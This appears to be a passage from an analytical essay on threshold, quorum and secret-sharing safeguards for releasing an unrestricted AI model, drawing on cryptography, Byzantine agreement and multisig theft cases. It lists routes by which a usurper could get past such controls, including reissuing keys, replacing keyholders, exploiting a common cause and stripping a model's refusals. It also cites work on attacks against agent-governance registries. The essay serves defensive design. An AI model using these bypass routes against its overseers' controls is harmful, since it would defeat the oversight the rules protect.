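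PBFT also needs members who give the same answer to the same request and who fail independently. To make failures independent, Castro and Liskov recommend that every computer have different software, a different password and a different administrator. PBFT cannot replace secret sharing, because any one member can leak the log. Members can also agree on a false entry. Lamport and colleagues note that when a sensor is faulty, an agreement procedure can at most ensure that everyone uses the same value. Similarly, if the executive submits a false reason for a release, all ten record-keepers will record it.

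### Identifying the culprits after a conflict

If more than f members are corrupted, the guarantees fail, but the signatures may still show who was responsible. Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2020) worked out in *BFT Protocol Forensics* what an investigator can prove after honest members have accepted conflicting decisions.

In the simplest case, both decisions come from the same leader's turn. Each has seven signatures, so at least four of the ten members signed both. No honest member would do that, so the two sets of signatures prove that those members were dishonest.

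Corrupted members can be subtler and wait for a new leader. They help complete the first decision, then hide it by sending the new leader an older record of what they had agreed to. The new leader can then persuade honest members who missed the first decision to accept a conflicting one. But the corrupted members signed both the first decision and the misleading report, and this contradiction identifies at least four of them. The investigator needs only one honest member's stored messages to find the contradiction.

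Sheng and colleagues proved that, in a version of PBFT where members sign every message, an investigator can always identify at least f + 1 culprits if no more than 2f members are corrupted. With ten record-keepers, the investigator can identify at least four culprits when four to six are corrupted. When seven are corrupted, no method can guarantee proof against even one. A usurper among the record-keepers therefore needs three recruits to split the log, and six to have a chance of doing so without leaving proof.

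The theorem does not cover blocking. A missing signature proves nothing, because an unsent message looks the same as a late one.

Small design choices can remove the proof without making the protocol less safe against three corrupted members. Castro and Liskov's implementation replaced most signatures with message authentication codes because their computers could produce them about a thousand times faster. The sender and receiver compute each code from a shared secret key. The code convinces the receiver but not an investigator, because the receiver could have made it too. Sheng and colleagues proved that nobody can be sure of identifying any culprit in that version. Threshold signatures cause a similar problem because they need not show who signed, so an investigator needs signatures that list the signers. Protocols that rely on deadlines to tolerate corruption in just under half of their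 members allow proof against at most one culprit, whatever their design.

Even a sound proof identifies keys, not the people who used them. If the usurper stole a record-keeper's key and signed both entries with it, the investigation would wrongly identify the record-keeper as the culprit.

Many ordinary company databases offer less protection against a corrupt member than any of these protocols. They keep their copies consistent with Raft or Paxos, which assume that a computer may crash but will never send false messages. *CFT-Forensics* (2023) notes that even one Byzantine member can break agreement in protocols of this type, and shows how to modify them so that an investigator can prove which member did it. If a developer stores its approval log in such a database, a person who controls just one of its computers may be able to make copies of the log disagree.

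### Applications to AI systems

*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes that 3f + 1 AI modules receive the same input and use a protocol such as PBFT to agree on an action. The modules should differ in design and training so that they don't all make the same mistake. A self-driving car, for example, might brake only if enough of its modules vote to brake.

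In one of their examples, five modules tolerate one faulty module, and the system acts after three or four have agreed. By the overlap rule, three is too few to rule out conflicting decisions, because two groups of three might share only the faulty module, which could vote for both. Two groups of four share at least three modules, at least two of which are not faulty.

*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) comes closer to the record-keepers' problem. It studies SAGA, a system whose central registry records which person owns each AI agent and which agents may contact each other. It shows that a compromised registry could admit an agent that no identifiable person owns, or report to an owner that it had shut out a dangerous agent while leaving that agent active.

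Their strongest defence keeps 3f + 1 copies of the registry's database and 3g + 1 copies of the software that enforces its rules, so that it can withstand f compromised copies of the database and g of the software. This prevents the attacks that change or block records, but not leaks. For the most common type of request, the protected registry handled only about 1% as many requests as the original system. Castro and Liskov, by comparison, had built a file system with PBFT that was only 3% slower than a standard one. The low speed matters for a registry that serves many agents, but hardly at all for an approval log with a few entries a day.

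Laws and colleagues also tested faster defences that detect cheating instead of preventing it. One compares the registry's network traffic with its database, and kept about 95% of the original speed. Another has users send test requests whose answers they already know, and kept about 85%. With four tests every 15 seconds, an attacker who accepts a 10% risk of detection within a minute can cheat on only about 1 request in 150. The tests work only if the attacker can't tell them from ordinary requests. Detection may also come too late for an irreversible action, such as copying a model's files out of the company.

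*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) argues that the classical guarantees do not apply to networks of agents based on language models. The classical protocols assume that honest members give identical answers, but these agents' outputs are partly random. The protocols also assume a fixed, known number of compromised members, but that number can grow as one agent corrupts others.

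The objection about randomness is serious for modules that vote on their own freely written answers, because honest modules may disagree. It matters much less when members vote on whether to sign a fixed text, as the record-keepers do. The other objection applies to people as well as to agents, though Chu overstates the assumption. PBFT works without anyone knowing how many members are corrupted, as long as no more than f are corrupted at the same time, but recruitment can break that limit too.

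All of these works count faulty machines or programs, not recruits. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) puts agents that make honest mistakes in the same category as hostile ones, because the other agents can't tell them apart. That makes sense for a protocol but not for counting recruits. To turn a count of machines into a count of people, a developer has to ask who can control each machine. If a company runs its approval log on ten computers and one administrator manages four of them, that administrator can block the log without recruiting anyone.

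## Counting when keyholders are unequal or can be bypassed

Using a threshold such as 5 of 9 means assuming that keyholders are interchangeable and that collecting approvals is the only way to act. Both assumptions often fail in real companies. An administrator who manages four of ten computers counts as four members, and a person who can issue replacement keys may not need anyone else's approval.

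In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri describe a company that divides each purchase into four steps: placing the order, checking the invoice, checking the goods and authorising payment. Its policy requires at least three people to be involved. Alice works in the warehouse and in finance, so she can check goods and authorise payment. Bob works in accounting and in quality control, so he can check invoices and place orders. Together they can complete all four steps without a third person and pay for goods that never arrived.

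### Listing groups instead of counting members

An *access structure* is the list of all groups that can act. A group that can act still can after someone joins it, so the designer needs to list only the groups that need every member to act. In a 5-of-9 scheme, these are the 126 groups of exactly five people, so the threshold of 5 is enough to describe them.

When keyholders are unequal, the number who must be corrupt to defeat the safeguard depends on who they are. Shamir suggested that a company could give its president three shares, each vice-president two and each other executive one, with a threshold of three shares. A dishonest president could then act alone, while a dishonest ordinary executive would need to recruit either a vice-president or two other ordinary executives.

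The counterpart of the access structure is the *adversary structure*, the list of groups that an adversary might corrupt together. An adversary who can corrupt a group can also corrupt any part of it, so here the designer writes down only the largest groups. A release rule is safe if no group belongs to both structures.

A fault bound f is the special case in which the adversary might corrupt any f members, but no more. The list can describe a company more precisely. In the running example, the designer might decide to guard against two possibilities:

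- the executive who manages the engineers, together with all three engineers
- any two of the nine keyholders

Neither group has five keys, so the release rule is safe against this adversary.

### When the keyholders must compute something together

Keyholders who generate a key without a dealer must also compute a correct result from private inputs, even if some of them are corrupted. Cryptographers call this *secure multi-party computation*. In 1997 Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer worked out which adversary structures it can withstand. *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation*, by Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer, restates their two conditions for security that holds however much computing power the adversary has.

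Corruption is *passive* when corrupted members follow the protocol but pool what they see. Under passive corruption, the members can compute any function securely exactly when no two groups in the adversary structure together include every member. If two groups did, the computation would amount to one between two parties who distrust each other, and two such parties can't securely compute even some simple functions. Suppose they want to learn only whether both approve. A party who votes no already knows the result, so it should learn nothing about the other's vote, but no exchange of messages between the two can guarantee this to both.

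If corrupted members may also lie (*active* corruption), no three groups may together include everyone. Otherwise, three generals could each simulate one group and reach agreement despite a traitor, which is impossible. When the groups are all those of size f, the two conditions become n > 2f and n > 3f.

The running example meets both conditions. The manager's group has four members and any other group has two, so three different groups include at most 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 of the nine keyholders. The nine can therefore generate a key safely even if the manager and all three engineers lie. To cover that case with only a fault bound, a designer would have to set f to 4 and use 13 keyholders.

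However, the guarantee would fail if the adversary could also corrupt just one more group, consisting of the other two executives and one director. That group, the manager's group, and the pair of the other director and the evaluator together include all nine people.

The condition for active corruption can be relaxed. Fitzi and colleagues note that "no two groups" is enough if the members accept a negligible chance of error and have a broadcast channel, which prevents anyone from sending different messages to different people. *Span Programs and General Secure Multi-Party Computation* shows that it is also enough if security may depend on limits to the adversary's computing power.

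Fitzi and colleagues also allow for an adversary who controls some members and only reads the data of others. This suits a company where one engineer might falsify messages while another would at most leak them. They proved that for some adversary structures, the length of every protocol grows exponentially with the number of members, though this is unlikely to be a problem with nine keyholders.

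### Quorums for an administrator with four computers

If ten computers keep an approval log and a quorum of seven must sign each entry, an administrator who manages four of the computers can block the log alone or get conflicting entries signed. *Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) shows how to choose quorums for such a case. It starts from a list of the groups of computers that might fail together, and one of its examples is computers in the same administrative domain.

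Their condition for signed entries follows in three steps:

1. The log must keep working without any one group on the list, so everyone outside that group must be able to form a quorum.
2. Take two such quorums. The members they share are the people outside both of the groups left out.
3. At least one of those shared members must be honest, so they must not all fit inside a third group on the list.

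Suitable quorums therefore exist exactly when no three groups on the list together include everyone. If the entries are not signed, no four groups may together include everyone. A reader of the log must then rely on what members report, and could not rule out that the honest members reporting the true entry were lying if they all belonged to one group on the list. When every group has size f, the requirement is n > 3f for signed entries and n > 4f for unsigned ones.

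Suppose the list for the ten computers contains the administrator's four as one group, and every possible pair. Any three groups on the list include at most eight computers in total, so suitable quorums exist. An entry could become binding once all six computers that aren't the administrator's, or any eight of the ten, have signed it.

| | Quorum of any seven | Quorum of the other six, or any eight |
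|---|---|---|
| Other computers the administrator needs to block an entry | 0 | 1 |
| Other computers the administrator needs to get conflicting entries signed | 0 | 2 |
| Computers needed to block an entry without the administrator | 4 | 3 |

The new rule somewhat weakens protection against three unconnected record-keepers but adds protection against one well-placed administrator. This tradeoff is worthwhile if the designer has correctly judged who is connected to whom.

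A published list could help an attacker because it shows which combinations of failures the system was not designed to survive. Malkhi and Reiter therefore describe quorums that work without giving users the list, but these need at least 5f members when the groups are of equal size.

### The Nakamoto coefficient

The methods so far assume that the usurper attacks the voting rule. The *minimum Nakamoto coefficient*, which Srinivasan and Lee proposed for cryptocurrencies in *Quantifying Decentralization* (2017), also covers attacks on other parts of the system. To calculate it, an analyst lists the system's essential parts, finds the smallest number of parties that could control each one, usually by holding 51% of it, and takes the lowest of these numbers.

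They applied it to six parts of Bitcoin and of Ethereum, another cryptocurrency:

- the miners who add transactions to the record
- the software that users run
- the developers who write that software
- the exchanges where people trade the currency
- the computers in the network
- the owners of the currency

Both systems scored 1. Each had many miners and owners, but most of its users ran the same program, so an attacker who compromised that program's code would compromise the network. Trail of Bits, a security company, similarly showed that a subset of participants can gain control of a blockchain through its software, network or consensus protocol without breaking any cryptography.

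The score depends on the list of parts, as Srinivasan and Lee acknowledge. If "founder and spokesman" is an essential part, Ethereum scores 1 no matter which software people use. If the analyst counts countries that host miners, Bitcoin scored 1 at the time because of China.

The coefficient also counts parties rather than people, so a program counts as one party even though changing it may take the cooperation of several developers. Two developers had written more than half of the changes to Ethereum's main program, but this does not show whether either of them could have slipped in a malicious change alone.

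### Counting over every route

The same approach works for keyholders:

1. Define the action by its result. "Somebody runs a model that will not refuse" is better than "the release machine unlocks the file", because it includes ways of getting such a model without the machine.
2. List every route to that result. Besides ordinary approval, these include recovering lost keys, replacing keyholders, changing the threshold and updating the software.
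3. For each route, write down the groups that can complete it from beginning to end.
4. In each group, cross out the usurper and anyone who would help without knowing the purpose. The people left are the recruits.
5. Take the smallest number of recruits over all groups and routes.

Keyholders who don't need to be recruited have to be crossed out before the groups are compared, because the smallest group may not need the fewest recruits. Five keyholders, three of whom sign whatever the usurper gives them, may be easier to assemble than two who check everything.

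Li and colleagues proved that, in general, checking that no k−1 people together have all the permissions for a task is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem is hard for the same reason as *set covering*, which asks whether a few of the available sets are enough to include every item. But the work grows exponentially only with k. If 20 people have any relevant permission, there are 190 pairs to check and 1,140 groups of three, which is manageable by hand or with a short program.

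Suppose the developer with nine keyholders also has these arrangements. The executive who manages the engineers can work with any one of them to reissue lost keys. Any two executives can appoint and remove keyholders. Any seven keyholders can change the threshold. One engineer can change the release machine's software if another approves the change. Some researchers outside the group of nine can fine-tune the company's ordinary models.

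The table shows how many people the executive who manages the engineers would have to recruit. The third column assumes that the engineers judge every request for themselves, and the last assumes that they approve whatever their manager describes as routine.

| Route | Who can complete it | Recruits if the engineers judge for themselves | Recruits if the engineers do as they are told |
|---|---|---|---|
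| Ordinary release | Any five keyholders | 4 | 1 |
| Reissuing lost keys | The executive and one engineer | 1 | 0 |
| Replacing keyholders | The executive, a second executive and three new keyholders who sign without asking why | 1 | 1 |
| Lowering the threshold | Any seven keyholders | 6 | 3 |
| Changing the software to keep a copy of the key | One engineer who writes the change and one who approves it | 2 | 1 |
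| Removing an ordinary model's refusals | One researcher | 1 | 1 |

Over all the routes, the executive needs one recruit instead of four, or none if the engineers are obedient.

In the first row, an executive with obedient engineers controls four keys, and any of the other five keyholders can supply the fifth. One organisation can similarly hold several supposedly separate keys, as happened before the 2022 Ronin cryptocurrency theft.

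Engineers who know the purpose and obey anyway count as recruits, so the strict count goes back to four. Reaching four this way is still much easier than having four separate conversations with colleagues, because the executive gives one instruction to three people whose careers depend on him.

In the payment card industry, a manager and their direct reports must not together hold enough shares of a cryptographic key to form a quorum, according to Securitm's *PIN Security Requirements*. The running example meets this rule because the executive and the engineers have four keys and need five. The rule ensures only that the manager's team needs at least one person from outside it. Organisations too small to meet the reporting requirements can use a stricter option that bars the manager from holding a share. If the developer gave the executive's key to someone outside the team, the executive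 would need to recruit two outsiders for an ordinary release instead of one.

Key recovery is worse because it makes the threshold irrelevant. Under Shamir's scheme, any five keyholders can calculate a lost share, since five points determine the curve, but two keyholders can't. So a company that lets two people reissue keys must have kept a backup of the key or its shares, or built a machine that accepts new keys when two people approve them. The executive and an engineer can then report that four colleagues have lost their keys, issue the replacements to themselves and sign five times. The engineer might well believe the report, since people do lose keys, as happened in the cryptologists' election in 2025.

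Replacing keyholders lets the usurper choose who helps, though it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of people who do. Two executives who appoint three new keyholders will pick people who sign without asking why, whereas the engineers, directors or evaluator they replace might have asked.

If the developer raised the threshold from 5 to 7, only the first row would change, to six recruits or three. The minimum would still be one or zero. The developer should instead fix the weakest route first, for example by requiring five current keyholders to reissue a key. A company that lost five keys would then be locked out permanently, but the minimum with obedient engineers would rise from zero to one. Further improvement would require changes to several other routes.

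Analysts also have to repeat the count for each possible usurper. A director who wants an ordinary release needs four recruits if everyone judges independently. If the engineers obey their manager, the director needs to recruit only the manager, because the engineers will supply three more keys.

The count is an upper limit on the number of recruits a usurper needs, because omitting a route can make it too high but never too low. It gets closer to the true number as the list of routes gets more complete.

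A second route weakens a release rule but strengthens a shutdown rule, because a usurper who wants to prevent a shutdown has to close every route to it. Suppose any two keyholders can shut down a model, and the data centre's staff can also cut its power without asking them. A usurper who has won over or isolated every other keyholder still has to stop the staff from cutting the power.

### Requiring an outsider's approval

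Another way to deal with obedient engineers is to require approvals from separate groups. Li, Wang and Tripunitara (2005), in *Beyond Separation of Duty*, point out that a rule requiring at least k people can't specify what qualifications those people must have. They propose a formal language for policies that specify both the number of people and their qualifications.

In the running example, there are six insiders (the executives and engineers) and three outsiders (the directors and the evaluator). The developer could require approval from three insiders and one outsider, but no system of weighted votes can express this rule. Suppose an insider's approval is worth *a* points and an outsider's is worth *b*. Three insiders and one outsider must reach the required total and six insiders must not, so *b* must be more than 3*a*. Two insiders and three outsiders must also fall short, so 2*b*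 must be less than *a*, which contradicts the first condition.

Secret sharing can enforce the rule by splitting the key into two secrets. If the key is 9, as in the earlier example, the developer picks two random numbers that add up to 9 modulo 17, such as 4 and 5. It shares the 4 among the insiders so that any three can recover it, and gives the 5 to each outsider. Six insiders who pool their shares learn only the 4, which leaves all 17 possible keys equally likely. To require two outsiders, the developer would share the 5 so that any two outsiders can recover it.

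| Rule | Recruits if everyone judges independently | Recruits if the engineers obey | Recruits if all insiders obey | Corrupted keyholders needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any 5 of 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 insiders and 1 outsider | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 insiders and 2 outsiders | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the separate-groups rule requires one outsider, it needs only four approvals, so it is weaker than 5 of 9 when everyone judges independently. When the engineers obey the executive, the executive needs one more approval under either rule. Under 5 of 9, either of the other two executives can provide it, but under the separate-groups rule it has to come from a director or the evaluator, none of whom works for the company.

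Requiring approval from three insiders and two outsiders gives better protection. This is still five approvals, as in 5 of 9, but when the engineers obey the executive, the executive must find two recruits instead of one. The third obedient engineer doesn't help because only three insiders' approvals count, and even an executive who controls every insider still needs two outsiders. The drawback is that any two outsiders can block a release, on purpose or by being unreachable. That is probably acceptable for releasing an unrestricted model, but a shutdown should not depend on the same rule.

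These figures hold only for the voting route, so the developer would still have to bring key recovery and the other routes up to the same standard. They also hold only if the executive cannot influence the outsiders. If the executive chose both directors and they sign whatever the executive recommends, the number of recruits needed under the strictest of the three rules falls from two to zero.

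## Checking whether keyholders are corrupted independently

Two directors who owe their seats to the same executive may both sign whatever that executive recommends. Theorems about secret sharing and Byzantine agreement don't rule this out, because they assume only that at most f keyholders are corrupted, not that they are corrupted independently. A 5-of-9 key is safe from an executive and three engineers who obey the executive, since four shares reveal nothing about the key, but any five corrupted keyholders can rebuild it, even if they have never met.

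Independence matters when a designer has to argue that the limit will hold. Setting f to 4 amounts to predicting that nobody will corrupt a fifth keyholder. The usual argument is that each keyholder is unlikely to be corruptible, so five corruptible keyholders are very unlikely. This multiplies the individual probabilities, which is correct only if the events are independent. Castro and Liskov's advice to give each computer different software and a different administrator supports this argument, although their proof doesn't require independence.

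### What a common cause does to a 5-of-9 rule

Suppose each of nine keyholders has a 10% chance of being corruptible, meaning that an outside usurper could get that person's approval somehow. If the nine are independent, the chance that five particular people are corruptible and the other four are not is 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴, or about 0.00066%. There are 126 ways to choose the five, so the chance that exactly five are corruptible is about 0.083%. Adding the much smaller chances of six or more gives a 0.089% chance, or about 1 in 1,100, that at least five are corruptible.

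A *common cause* is one event or influence that corrupts several keyholders at once. Suppose there is a 5% chance that people at the company come to believe a rival is about to ruin them and only an improper release can prevent it. If they do, each keyholder has a 70% chance of being corruptible; otherwise the chance is 6.84%. This keeps the average at 10%, because 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.0684 ≈ 0.1. Someone who assessed the keyholders one at a time would see no difference from the independent case.

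If the belief takes hold, the chance that five or more keyholders are corruptible is 90%. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.015%. The overall chance is 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 0.015%, or about 4.5%, which is fifty times the figure for independent corruption. Yet the correlation between any two keyholders is 0.21, which many people would call weak.

The usual remedies work much less well against a common cause:

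| Rule | Chance that enough keyholders are corruptible, if independent | The same, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 0.089% | 4.5% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.0003% | 2.3% |
| 11 of 21 | 0.00014% | 4.9% |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 7 cuts the independent risk by a factor of about 300 but only halves the risk from the common cause. Enlarging the group to 21 while still requiring a bare majority slightly increases the risk, because once each person is more likely than not to give in, a larger group is more likely to have a corruptible majority.

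Cutting the chance of the common cause from 5% to 2.5% would help a 5-of-9 rule as much as raising the threshold to 7, and it would not make the key easier to block.

For the executive in the running example, who already holds a key and needs four of the other eight, the risk rises from 0.5% to 4.8%. The increase is only about tenfold because the independent risk was already higher.

The 0.09% figure for 5 of 9, which assumes independence, is also very fragile, because a common cause of the same strength with a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring would double it. A designer who quotes 0.09% is therefore claiming to have ruled out every such cause with about that probability or higher, and it's hard to see how anyone could do that for nine people.

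### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Computer scientists have tested the assumption of independence on software, which can be run a million times, unlike an attempted power grab. In *N-version programming*, several people each write a program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority's output is used. If the versions fail independently, three ordinary programs can be far more reliable together than one very good one.

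For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that determines from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every version. They then ran all 27 versions on a million new inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

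Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect about 127 inputs with more than one failure.

The common faults Knight and Leveson examined all appeared at both universities, so classmates thinking alike does not explain this. Some came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them was zero, forgetting that it could also be 180 degrees. The student with the most professional experience of such systems wrote a program that shared several faults with other programs.

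The published counts also show how much voting would have helped. A version picked at random failed on about 700 inputs in a million. In a random group of three, at least two versions failed together on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with about one if failures had been independent. Voting would therefore have made the system about 19 times more reliable, not the more than 600 times expected if failures were independent.

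Although the versions did not fail independently, no input caused more than eight of the 27 to fail, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right every time. The number of corrupted keyholders could also stay within a limit without independence, but a designer would need some other reason to expect that.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one fairly short program, and that their result did not mean multiple versions were useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, where they accused some critics of misdescribing their work.

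### Why separate work doesn't guarantee independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how people who never communicate can fail together. Imagine drawing programmers at random from a large population. For each input, let θ be the fraction of the population whose programs would fail on it. Two programmers drawn at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives:

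probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be the square of the average failure probability. The actual probability is that square plus the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if all inputs that arise in practice are equally difficult. If some are harder than others, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even though no programmer influenced another.

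For keyholders, the usurper's approach corresponds to the input. Suppose the usurper has ten possible pretexts, only one of which would convince any keyholder, and that one would convince them all. A keyholder who hears a pretext chosen at random signs 10% of the time. If keyholders signed independently, five who heard the same pretext would all sign 1 time in 100,000. In fact they would all sign 1 time in 10, and so would 500 keyholders.

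Programs in an experiment receive random inputs, but a usurper can pick the best pretext and use it on everyone, so the highest value of θ matters more than the average. The usurper can also choose when to act. The 4.5% figure for the 5-of-9 rule assumes that the usurper acts at a random moment. If the usurper can tell when the staff have begun to panic about the rival, and waits until then, the chance of finding five corruptible keyholders is 90%.

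Training can make keyholders more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, which builds on Eckhardt and Lee's model, examines how debugging may make each version of a program more reliable but the set of versions less diverse. If all nine keyholders take the same course on fraud, each of them will probably catch more tricks, but a trick the course leaves out may work on all nine.

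Dependence can also help the defenders. Suppose an appeal to save the company would sway 20% of the engineers and none of the directors, and an appeal to the public good would sway 20% of the directors and none of the engineers. If the usurper picks one appeal at random and makes it to everyone, each keyholder has a 10% chance of giving in. An engineer and a director will never both give in, because no single appeal works on both. If their decisions were independent, a given pair would both give in 1% of the time.

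This advantage disappears if the usurper can make a different appeal to each group. The chance of winning over both people is then 20% × 20%, or 4%. Requiring all keyholders to see and sign the same written justification can therefore provide protection that a higher threshold doesn't.

Deliberate variety seems to work fairly well for computers. *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance: Myth or Reality?* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2011) examined about 15 years of reported vulnerabilities in 11 operating systems and found that several combinations of systems shared few of them. This supports running an approval log on different operating systems. It is weaker evidence about security as a whole, because computers with different operating systems may still run the same approval software.

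Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that at very high levels of reliability, no experiment can establish that separately written programs fail independently, because joint failures would be too rare to measure in any feasible number of tests. A company has much less evidence about human keyholders, since it doesn't have a million trials to learn from and may have none.

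### Putting probabilities in place of the fixed bound

Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) would drop the fixed bound altogether. In *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, they point out that it is always possible for more than f machines to fail, so a protocol's guarantee is never better than the probability that the bound holds. They propose calculating that probability from each machine's chance of failure. For Raft, the protocol that many company databases use, they found that three machines with a 1% chance of failure each are safe and working 99.97% of the time. Nine cheaper machines with an 8% chance each do equally well.

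Their method also shows differences that the fixed bound does not capture. PBFT tolerates one corrupted member with either four or five members, and needs seven to tolerate two. But a fifth member raises the quorum from three to four. If each member has a 1% chance of being corrupted, this makes conflicting decisions about 60 times less likely but raises the chance that the system stalls from roughly 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 1,000.

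The same approach could allow for differences between keyholders. Frank and colleagues suggest assigning a lower probability of failure to a party with a long-standing contract and a higher one to a party from an enemy state, and changing these probabilities in response to events. A company could likewise assign different probabilities to an engineer in her first month and a director with ten years' service, although its numbers would be guesses, unlike machine failure rates, which come from large fleets that operators monitor every day.

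Frank and colleagues acknowledge that real faults cluster, for example around software updates and newly discovered vulnerabilities. But their calculations assume that faults are independent, and they describe modelling correlated failures as an open challenge. Their percentages are therefore best read as applying to faults with no common cause.

As in the 5-of-9 calculation, a designer can more simply list the plausible common causes, estimate the chance of each, work out the risk if it occurs, and combine the results. The estimates will be rough, but they will still show whether the risk comes mostly from coincidence or from one event, and these call for different remedies.

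Appointing AI systems as extra keyholders would raise the same problem. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) considers AI validators that follow every rule of a protocol but share data, tools, prompts or the models they were derived from. A full quorum of such validators may honestly approve the same invalid step. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to making extra versions. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that cheap AI-written code has led people to experiment with many versions of a program again. Nine copies of one model are also cheap, but a prompt that deceives one copy will probably deceive most of them.

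### What thieves had to compromise

The best public record of attacks on threshold rules comes from cryptocurrency. Many companies keep funds in *multi-signature* wallets, which release money only when a set number of keyholders sign. Attackers who defeat these wallets can steal very large sums, and outsiders can see the resulting payments.

| Theft | Threshold on paper | What the attackers used | Approximate loss |
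|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, March 2022 | 5 of 9 | One company's systems, which gave access to five keys | $620 million |
| Harmony's Horizon bridge, June 2022 | 2 of 5 | Two stolen keys | $100 million |
| Bybit, February 2025 | 3 of 6 | One supplier's signing software, which deceived the signers | $1.46 billion |
| Drift, April 2026 | 2 of 5 | Two deceived council members | $285 million |
| Liquid, September 2026 | 11 of 15 | A bug in software that the signers shared | $320 million, most of it returned |

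Ronin is a blockchain built for an online game, and thieves attacked its *bridge*, which moves money to and from other blockchains. The bridge had nine keys and required signatures from five. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the game's developer, Sky Mavis, controlled four of the keys, and the attackers reached all four through one compromised employee's access. The fifth signature came from a separate organisation, the Axie DAO, which had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf during a busy period in November 2021. The arrangement ended the next month, but nobody revoked the permission. A rule that seemed to require five parties therefore depended on the security of one company, which took six days to notice the theft. Fortune's *Hackers steal $100 million in crypto from Harmony Horizon bridge* (2022) puts the loss at about $620 million.

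Ronin responded by adding keyholders, and planned to go from nine to 21 and eventually to more than 100. That helps if other organisations hold the new keys and protect them separately. If Sky Mavis had held 11 of the 21 keys, the same intrusion would have been enough.

The Harmony theft looks more like the attack a threshold is meant to make difficult. Halborn's *Explained* reports that the attackers stole two private keys, the number the bridge required. Harmony's chief executive also blamed stolen keys rather than a flaw in the bridge, according to the news site ForkLog. The main weakness was the low threshold of two keys out of five.

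Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain that the attackers who hacked Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, altered what the signers saw on their screens. The signers thought they were approving a routine transfer but were handing over control of the wallet, so the attackers didn't need to steal any signer's key. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) gives the threshold as three of six. As Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) points out, all the signers used the same compromised interface, so a threshold of six of six might well have failed too. Each signer had a separate device that could have shown what they were signing, but according to an analyst in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, they approved without checking the full details on it.

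The attack on Drift, a trading platform, relied much more on personal contact. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) describes how attackers posing as a trading firm began meeting Drift's staff in the autumn of 2025. They went to conferences, took part in working sessions, helped fix small problems and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. They then deceived two of the five members of Drift's security council into signing transactions that gave away control of the platform. The signatures did not expire, so the attackers could use them later. Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (2026) reports that the council approved the transactions weeks before they took effect. Drift had no waiting period between approval and execution, so the theft took minutes.

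Crowell & Moring, a law firm, recommends a delay of one to three days and a threshold of at least three of five. The delay is probably more useful. Attackers who spent half a year befriending an organisation could perhaps have deceived one more member, whereas a delay gives everyone else time to find out what the council has signed.

Liquid is a network for moving bitcoin, run by a federation of companies. Fifteen of them operate the computers that guard its funds, and any payment needs 11 signatures. *Liquid hack* (Narula, 2026), an early account that warns it may contain mistakes, explains that the attackers stole no signing keys. They exploited a programming error to create about 4,000 counterfeit coins inside the network, then asked to exchange them for real bitcoin. The signers' computers ran the usual checks, found nothing wrong and paid. Narula argues that even 100,000 signers would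 not have made a meaningful difference. The attackers later returned about 3,400 of the bitcoin.

Gizmodo's *Hackers Drain $320 Million From Bitcoin's Liquid Network* reports that computers running older software rejected the bad transaction. They had missed an update in which a programmer, trying to fix a different error, introduced this one. Too few computers had this accidental protection to stop the theft, but a federation that deliberately ran several separately written programs might have had enough computers reject the transaction.

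AI has made software flaws easier to exploit. The research organisation Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, was a real jump in AI's ability to exploit them.

In the three cases with the highest thresholds, the attackers found something the keyholders had in common. In the other two, they seem to have obtained approvals one by one, but they needed only two. Five cases can't establish a pattern, but these fit the calculation for the 5-of-9 rule, which suggests that gathering five separate approvals is so hard that a capable attacker would look for a common cause instead. An even larger threshold may have failed in 2026. White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* describes a theft from a network where 100 of 150 members must take part in every signature and the key is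 replaced every three days. Chainflip said it had found out how the key was exposed, but it had not published the explanation when White wrote.

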